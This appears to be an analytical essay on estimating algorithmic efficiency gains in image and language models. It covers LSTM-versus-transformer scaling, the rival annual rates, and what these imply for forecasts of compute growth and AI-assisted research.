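A product is also wrong if two of its factors include the same gain. In explaining the 2012 contest, it is easy to count convolution twice. Convolution is part of AlexNet's algorithm, so any figure for AlexNet's algorithmic advantage over the runner-up already includes it, and a separate factor would count it again. Between LeNet-5 and AlexNet, the presence of convolution contributes a factor of 1, because both networks use it.

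Training images can be double-counted in a similar way. The 190,000-fold growth in training compute from LeNet-5 to AlexNet already includes the 20-fold growth in training images, so multiplying it by 20 would include that growth twice. The extra images also gave the network new information, but neither figure measures how much that improved its accuracy.

### A 22,000-fold gain in language models

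The most detailed test of multiplication comes from research on language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper that applied Erdil and Besiroglu's approach to text, implies that algorithms reduced the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the inventions that produced that gain.

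They began with ablations on a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They changed one ingredient at a time and measured the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest level that every version could reach.

| Newer ingredient | Older alternative | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each block of layers | Normalisation after each block | 1.87 |
| AdamW | Ordinary gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
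| Rotary encoding of each token's position | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU non-linearity | GeLU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler normalisation | LayerNorm | 1.09 |
| Best learning-rate schedule | Other common schedules | Under 1.05 |

No single change doubled efficiency, and the changes achieved less together than their separate gains implied. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer that reversed four of the newer choices together. Multiplying the four separate gains gives 3.55, but the modern transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as the retro one. They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, an older network that reads a text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold difference, but the measured difference was 7.9-fold.

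They attribute this to how well the parts of a modern network suit one another. A Model T engine in a modern car might perform worse than it did in a Model T, so swapping only the engine would exaggerate how much engines had improved. An ablation that puts one old part into a modern network has the same problem.

The size of this effect is uncertain. The 1.33-fold and 7.9-fold figures come from curves fitted to many training runs. Using individual runs instead, Gundlach and colleagues got 2.7-fold and 5.9-fold. The gap between 2.7 and the predicted 3.55 is fairly small, so the individual runs give weaker evidence than the fitted curves that the four later changes overlap. The gain in the larger comparison, which includes the switch from LSTMs to transformers, is well below 21.7-fold by either method.

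### Comparing LSTMs and transformers at different scales

The ablations left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained, so Gundlach and colleagues tested whether some gains grow with compute. They trained each kind of network at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for transformers and 20.5 million for LSTMs. They then fitted a curve of the kind described above:

loss − 1.9 = A · C^(−a)

The 1.9 is their estimate of the irreducible loss, which remains even for a perfect model because no one can predict text exactly.

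| Network | Coefficient A | Exponent a |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Retro transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

The exponents for the LSTM and the transformers clearly differ, so the efficiency gain depends on the loss threshold. The modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a loss of 5.3 and 29 times as efficient at a loss of 4.4. At the compute typical of 2017, when the transformer appeared, the curves imply a 77-fold gain.

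The two transformers have nearly the same exponent, and Gundlach and colleagues treated the gain between them as constant. But if the two exponents are exactly right, a million-fold increase in compute would almost double the gain.

Gundlach and colleagues identified one other scale-dependent gain, which comes from changing how a compute budget is divided between a larger network and more text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published a rule that put most of a growing budget into network size. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that size and text should grow equally, a rule known as Chinchilla after their model. If the newer rule is correct, Gundlach and colleagues' formula gives a gain from switching to it of about 1.2-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP and 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical 2023 budget.

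Extrapolating all of this to the 2023 budget gives the following breakdown.

| Change | Gain | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to retro transformer, sized by the older rule | 352 | 72% |
| Newer rule for network size and text | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The factors in this table can be multiplied because each applies to the same amount of compute and the last one already allows for the overlap found in the ablations. The last factor also includes a 2-fold gain, estimated in other research and adopted by Gundlach and colleagues, from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total.

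For small models, Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the measured 7.9-fold gain by published estimates for mixture-of-experts, better data and better tokenization, which gave a total of about 76-fold. Their ablations suggest that multiplying probably overstates the total, and a lower total would strengthen their conclusion that small models gained much less than 22,000-fold.

A single invention can also look like steady progress. Compute budgets for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, so the transformer's advantage over the LSTM kept growing after 2017 without any new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts transformers. The efficiency of this series grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers.

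### How reliable is the reconstruction?

The 3,360-fold total depends on a very long extrapolation. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters and trained on 40 tokens per parameter, using about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The 2023 budget is about 65,000 times larger. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, holding the curves in place at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, which includes the original 22,000. Most of the gain still depended on scale under these changes.

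The LSTM's exponent is the weakest part of the calculation, because researchers spent years working out how to scale transformers and few have tried to do the same for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each kind of network and chose a one-layer LSTM because it did better than a two-layer one. They acknowledged that more tuning might improve the LSTM's scaling, which would reduce the transformer's advantage. Similarly, ordinary gradient descent long seemed much worse than Adam for training transformers, until other researchers found settings that nearly closed the gap.

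The reconstruction also falls 6.5-fold short of 22,000. Better data and tokenisation could explain the difference, as could errors in the exponents or in the 22,000 itself. That estimate comes from published results, so it is open to the selection bias that Whitfill described. Gundlach and colleagues report that Whitfill's correction could reduce estimated progress about tenfold, to roughly 2,200-fold. This is close to their own 3,360-fold total, but given the uncertainty in both figures, the agreement could easily be a coincidence. The correction doesn't apply to their total, which comes from experiments and doesn't have the same bias.

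### Replies to the study

Forethought accepted the main finding but argued that it may be understated. Gundlach and colleagues treated the gain from mixture-of-experts as a constant 2-fold, but Forethought cited one study that estimated a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and another that estimated a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. Both studies found that the gain grows with compute, but their estimates differ so much that the size of the effect is still unclear.

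Forethought also used figures from an earlier version of the study to compare efficiency gains under growing and fixed compute. With the historical growth in compute, efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every 7 months. With compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it rose 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Almost all of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to transformers, so the 13-month doubling time isn't a steady rate either.

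A separate objection is that much of the gain may have come from better training data. Gundlach and colleagues trained all their networks on the same web text, so their experiments couldn't measure this. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared improvements in models from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 with improvements in public datasets. The datasets ranged from a 2019 collection of about 9 billion tokens to much larger and more carefully filtered ones from 2025. On what they called a naive interpretation, better data accounted for most of the progress between 2019 and 2024.

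Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* likewise suggests that "algorithmic progress" may be a misnomer, because data quality could explain most of the improvement. Beren, in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, objects to using the term for whatever compute doesn't explain. If they are right, the 22,000-fold figure already includes the effect of better data, and multiplying it by a separate factor for data quality would count that effect twice.

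## What can a forecaster learn from these estimates?

Many forecasts of AI progress project training compute and algorithmic efficiency separately, multiply them to get effective compute, and find the date when it reaches a target. While compute is growing fast, the efficiency rate changes that date only modestly, but it becomes decisive if compute stops growing. The rate is also poorly known, with estimates for language models ranging from about 9% a year to 60-fold a year, partly because researchers measure different things.

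### From growth rates to dates

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives a typical calculation of growth in effective compute. Compute per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, spending on computing hardware 2.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency 3-fold. Multiplying these gives 11.25, which the paper rounds down to tenfold a year. Like the 7.5-million-fold estimate for 2012 to 2018, this figure is valid only if the efficiency gain holds for the largest systems.

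The next table shows how much the choice between the two ImageNet rates matters. It assumes the compute for the largest training runs keeps growing 5-fold a year, the recent rate according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The target of a million times today's effective compute is arbitrary.

| | Efficiency doubles every 9 months | Efficiency doubles every 16 months |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency gain over five years | 100-fold | 13-fold |
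| Growth in effective compute over five years | 320,000-fold | 42,000-fold |
| Time to reach the target | 5.5 years | 6.5 years |
| Time to reach the target if compute stays flat | 15 years | 27 years |

After five years, the faster rate gives almost eight times as much effective compute. This difference moves the date by only a year, because effective compute grows at least eightfold a year in both columns. If compute did not grow, the two dates would be almost 12 years apart.

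A rate measured on photographs may not apply to other kinds of AI. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a forecasting tool, starts from Erdil and Besiroglu's result for image recognition, given as 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, with an 80% interval of 0.244 to 0.775. Over five years, that is a 100-fold gain, with a range of 17-fold to 7,500-fold. Progress towards far more capable systems might be faster or slower than progress in vision, so the tool then applies a "domain transfer multiplier", which forecasters cannot estimate from ImageNet experiments.

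Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" forecast shows how assuming the wrong rate of progress can skew a forecast. She assumed that efficiency would double about every two and a half years, which gives only a 4-fold gain in five years, and her median date for transformative AI was around 2050. In an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho cites an argument that this date was more than a decade too late because she had underestimated progress in algorithms and data. Ho says her most recent estimate is probably somewhere in the 2030s.

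### Would a trend line have predicted AlexNet?

A forecaster who extrapolated the contest's results in 2011 would have predicted far too high an error for 2012. The best top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011, and continuing that trend in a straight line gives 23.4%. AlexNet's error was 16.4% without extra training images.

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* (2020) found that AlexNet was not a discontinuity, which it defined as a jump worth more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. It used the error rates of the contest's entrants from 2010 to 2012. AlexNet's error rate was 7 percentage points better than a straight-line trend predicted, or about three years of progress at 2.4 points a year. AI Impacts also tried the logarithm and the reciprocal of the error rate, which it considered more plausible measures because cutting errors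 from 2% to 1% should be harder than cutting them from 50% to 49%. The jump was less than ten years on both of those measures too.

However, the previous rate is calculated from only two earlier contests, and AI Impacts acknowledged that the shape of the curve before AlexNet was "entirely ambiguous". The last column below shows the same calculation with the 2011 error one point higher.

| Measure of progress | Jump found by AI Impacts | Jump if the 2011 error had been 26.8% |
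|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 3 years | 6 years |
| Logarithm of the error rate | 4 years | 9 years |
| Reciprocal of the error rate | 6 years | 12 years |

A one-point change in the error would have roughly doubled every jump and pushed the last one past the ten-year threshold. The contest's change of categories between 2010 and 2011 could easily have shifted the error by that much, so the study doesn't settle whether AlexNet broke the trend. Even a jump of less than ten years wouldn't show that anyone could have foreseen AlexNet's result.

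The trend followed the best hand-engineered systems, and AlexNet was a different kind of system. A forecaster watching hardware and data would have had more evidence. By 2010, several groups had used graphics chips to train convolutional networks many times faster, and the contest had supplied over a million labelled photographs. But nobody had a curve showing how a convolutional network's accuracy on such photographs rose with compute, so a forecaster could have seen that something might change but not how much.

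Forecasters now have longer series. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 AI models and 38 tests on one scale, using 1,324 published scores and the formula:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Each model has one capability score, and each test has its own difficulty and slope. Because the tests overlap, the scores are comparable even between models that never took the same test. GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, and the best available model's score rose by about 0.55 units a year.

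Even this series would have misled a forecaster slightly. A line fitted in September 2024 falls below the next year's results, probably because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Ho and colleagues tested how quickly their method would detect a doubling in the pace of progress. In simulations it usually took two to three months, but it raised false alarms in 38% of the runs with no acceleration. In the real data, they found that progress sped up from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year around April 2024.

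### Hardware or insight?

Shortly before AlexNet, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made opposing predictions about what would drive AI. From 2008, they debated whether a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind. This would be more plausible if most of the remaining progress was algorithmic, because the AI might find better algorithms by thinking. If it needed far more hardware, it would have to buy or build it, which is slower and easier to notice.

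Yudkowsky expected algorithms to matter much more than hardware. He guessed that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, and perhaps on one from 1996. Hanson wrote in 2011 that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously", and that new architectures had contributed little to recent successes.

People who have since gone back over the debate disagree about what AlexNet showed. The case for Hanson is that his sentence describes it almost exactly. Convolution and backpropagation were over 20 years old, and what changed most was that Krizhevsky's code ran them on graphics chips, which allowed a much larger network. Compute then kept growing for a decade, and most of the well-known results depended on it. Anyone who had believed Yudkowsky in 2008 would have found this much more surprising than anyone who had believed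 Hanson. (Hanson's record on other questions was mixed. He correctly expected AI systems to converge on similar designs, which makes improvements easier to share, but he also thought highly of Cyc, a hand-built database of facts that modern AI systems don't use.)

Yudkowsky's defenders reply with a thought experiment. If researchers in 2008 had received today's chips but not today's papers, they might have needed many years to work out how to use the chips. If they had received only the papers, they could have built a large machine from the hardware they had and started within a year or so. On this view, progress was limited by the time researchers took to think of experiments, program them and understand the results. The defenders also count learning how to scale up a network as an algorithmic advance.

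The record of AlexNet supports each side for a different period. Hardware held the field back for most of the years between LeNet-5 and AlexNet, but not in the last few. In 1998, the finished design would have been useless without faster chips. By 2009, Krizhevsky's routines ran about 240 billion operations per second on one graphics chip. At that speed, AlexNet's 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations would have taken about three weeks, if the network had fitted into the memory of the time.

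By 2012, every team in the contest could have afforded AlexNet's two graphics cards, but the rivals didn't have Krizhevsky's program or a reason to write one. Methods also mattered, since a similar network built by the same group beat the best hand-engineered system only when it used dropout.

Whether algorithms improved faster than hardware after AlexNet has opposite answers depending on whether a forecaster measures hardware by the price of computation or by the total amount used. Algorithmic efficiency on ImageNet improved 44-fold in seven years, which is more than the 11-fold fall in the price of computation that Hernandez and Brown assumed. But the compute used in the largest training runs grew far more than 44-fold, mostly because companies bought more chips.

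Yudkowsky later attributed the field's reliance on huge compute to the cognitive limits of its researchers, not to a basic fact about computer science. AlexNet's history can't refute this, because an efficient algorithm that nobody has found leaves no evidence either way. His guess about desktops was also about running a mind, not training one, and some language models now run on a laptop. But these models are much weaker than the largest ones and still needed a great deal of compute to train.

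### Current rates for language models

The best-known rate for language models comes from the 2024 paper *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which covered 231 models from 2012 to 2023. Tadepalli notes that it found the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls almost 3-fold a year. The estimate covers a period before reasoning models and excludes post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant.

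Newer estimates of algorithmic progress are higher. Ho and colleagues found about 6-fold a year with their combined scale. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, found 16- to 60-fold. Anson Ho's best guess in his essay, including post-training, was 10-fold.

| Estimate | Method | Fall in compute needed per year | Range |
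|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Formula fitted to models from 2012 to 2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 (with later data) |
| Ho and colleagues | Combined scale and three families of models | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI | Lines through the most efficient models of 2023 to 2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200 (around an overall guess of 20) |
| Epoch AI essay | Judgement based on the other estimates | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

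These four estimates aren't independent. Ho co-wrote the first two papers and the essay, and most of the estimates use similar public data about the same models.

The 6-fold estimate shows where much of the uncertainty comes from. Ho and colleagues assumed that a model's capability depends on its training compute as follows:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b rises as algorithms and data improve. To find k without mixing in better methods, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe. The average over three such families was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives:

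e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

Each family contained only four models, and the value of k differed between families. The annual gain is 4-fold with LLaMA 2's value of 0.20 and 20-fold with LLaMA 3.1's value of 0.12. The second estimate is higher because if compute helps less, better methods must explain more of the improvement. Ho and colleagues didn't know why LLaMA 3.1 was so different. They also assumed the gain is the same at every scale, because they had too little data to test this.

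MIRI's method makes fewer assumptions about compute but depends on even fewer models. It takes a fixed level of capability, finds the models that reached it with the least training compute at each date, and fits a line, so the slope can depend heavily on one or two models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A line through just these two models would imply a gain of about 5-fold every month, or about 240 million-fold a year.

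Outliers don't explain the whole result. In the forum discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, three capability levels that didn't include the suspect models still gave 16- to 26-fold a year. But newer models may also do better on tests because developers tuned them for those tests or because the questions leaked into the training data. Reasoning models also use extra compute when answering, which a count of training compute leaves out. Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who questioned the method, nevertheless agreed that 3-fold a year was too low for this kind of progress.

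Steven Byrnes was much more sceptical in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He estimated that, apart from the transformer and the 2022 correction to how companies sized their models, better learning algorithms had improved training efficiency less than 10-fold since 2018, or about 30% a year. He put most other gains in separate categories, such as better data, longer inputs and software tuned to particular chips.

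Byrnes argued that forecasters may count some of these gains twice, and that such gains can't continue indefinitely. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity, then buys more chips, and utilisation falls to 40% because the chips spend longer exchanging data. If its engineers get utilisation back to 60%, they might call this a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but anyone measuring the company's compute has already included it. Utilisation also can't exceed 100%, so this kind of work can't produce exponential growth for long.

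As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small language model by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2, a 2019 model, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train and nanochat $73, a 600-fold fall in seven years. Byrnes suggested that cheaper hardware might account for 6-fold, learning algorithms for 5-fold, chip-specific software for 2.5-fold and better data for 8-fold. These factors multiply to 600, but he chose them to fit the total, so they show only that his view is consistent with the 600-fold fall.

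Byrnes also warned that he had no experience of training language models. His figure is low partly because he defines progress narrowly, treating reasoning training, for example, as a change that efficiency can't measure. Critics answer that a small model with such training can match a larger one without it, which is a gain in efficiency by the usual definition. The wider definition is more useful for forecasting what AI systems will be able to do, while Byrnes's is better for judging how many new ideas researchers are finding.

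### Catching up and moving ahead

Matching an old model is easier than building a better one, so the two kinds of progress have different rates. The clearest reason is distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. DistilBERT, an early example cited in Ho's essay, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with only 3% of the teacher's training compute. On a graph of performance against compute, this looks like a more than 30-fold gain. But distillation works only after someone has trained the teacher, and it doesn't let a company with the largest existing training budget reach a new level of performance.

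The followers have other advantages. They know the target can be reached, they can often copy published methods, and they can collect data for the tests on which the leader did well.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports a similar split. At the frontier, training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold, while algorithmic improvements shared across the industry raised efficiency only 7.5-fold. Technical progress had its largest effects below the frontier, where it reduced the compute needed for existing capabilities. Companies also differed by up to 61-fold in the compute they needed for the same capability, so a less efficient company could improve greatly by adopting a rival's methods, even if no one discovered anything new.

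Ho and colleagues' results support the same conclusion, though less strongly. Efficiency improved 6-fold a year among the most capable models and 9-fold a year among models with the best methods for their compute, which weren't necessarily the most capable.

The 44-fold gain on ImageNet is also a catch-up rate, since it measures how much less compute later networks needed to match AlexNet. It is a reasonable starting point for predicting when an existing capability will take little compute, but a poor one for predicting when a new capability will appear.

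Regulators who use training compute to decide which models to control need to know the catch-up rate. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of 3- to 60-fold a year and argues that a compute threshold must keep falling to cover equally dangerous models. At those rates, the threshold would have to fall by a factor of between 9 and 3,600 over two years. The paper predicts that such rules will become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card is eventually enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

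### If compute stops growing

As a first estimate, Ho and colleagues' formula implies that better algorithms and data would still raise capability by about 0.3 units a year if training compute were held fixed. Progress would slow by almost half from the recent 0.55 units a year. Because k is uncertain, the estimate ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year.

This assumes that efficiency would keep improving at the same rate without larger training runs. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which summarises work by Gundlach and colleagues, attributes most past gains to methods whose advantage grows with compute. Tadepalli calculates that gains independent of scale were only about 9% a year. If nothing else improved, the same formula would give about 0.015 units a year, less than 3% of the recent pace.

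The second figure is almost certainly too low because it leaves out most of the benefit of better data and post-training. Ho observed in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and he thought better data explained this more easily than methods that need scale. But the gap between 0.3 and 0.015 shows how much the figure depends on why efficiency improved in the past, which forecasters can't learn from the usual estimates.

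Past gains may also have depended on scale because researchers were looking for methods that would work in ever-larger training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests that if compute stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that use small runs better. Academic groups already do this to some extent. No historical estimate can show how well that search would work, because the whole industry has not yet faced fixed compute for long.

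### If AI systems do more of the research

AI systems might also speed up algorithmic progress by doing the research. Better algorithms would produce more capable AI, which would find still better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues calculated how strong this loop would have to be to keep accelerating without adding compute or human researchers.

They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a rescaled version of Ho and colleagues' scale. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. The calculation multiplies three numbers:

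- **The return to research** is how much efficiency improves when research effort grows. Efficiency and research inputs had both roughly tripled each year, so they set this to 1.
- **The help from AI** is how much one more ECI point raises research effort.
- **The response of capability** is how much better algorithms raise the index. They estimated 6.5, which means that a 10% gain in efficiency adds roughly 0.65 points.

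The loop sustains itself if the product is greater than 1, which requires each ECI point to raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. A 15% increase in effort improves efficiency by about 15%, which adds roughly another ECI point.

For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. The models had gained 16 ECI points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, below the 15% needed. They considered the fourfold figure very likely too high, but thought the benefit per point was rising.

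The conclusion depends on the efficiency rate. Cunningham and colleagues used the 3-fold annual gain from the 2024 paper. The table repeats their calculation with other published rates and leaves the rest of their numbers unchanged.

| Annual efficiency gain | Increase in research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (Gundlach and colleagues, small models) | 42% |
| 3-fold | 15% |
| 6-fold | 9.4% |
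| 10-fold | 7.3% |

On the engineers' own figures, the loop is almost strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration at 6-fold a year, and already strong enough at 10-fold. That isn't a reason to believe such an acceleration has begun, because research inputs have probably also grown faster than the calculation assumes, which would lower the return to research and raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

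The calculation also leaves out any shortage of computing for experiments. In 2024, about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute went on experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If new methods need large tests, a company with a million AI researchers but no more chips than before would mostly have more experiments waiting to run. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Other ideas look bad at small scale but good at large scale. For example, training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason would probably have looked like a waste of time.

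One experiment suggests that AI agents doing research also run out of easy improvements. The evaluation group METR let AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that many people had already optimised. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements at about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The agents' progress curve came from a single run, and models are improving quickly, so the result is weak evidence of what the next generation could do.

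Compute might be less of a limit for two reasons. Better researchers could choose their experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite a test in which Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Improving training data might also take fewer large tests than developing a new architecture, and AI systems could help produce better data.

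A 2025 study by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used changes in the relative cost of researchers and experimental compute to measure directly whether researchers can replace compute, but the results were inconclusive. Ho expects the need for compute to be a strong limit, though he still sees about a 15% chance of efficiency improving 100,000-fold in a single year. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress. A cheaper alternative would be to ask research managers how much faster they would move with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.
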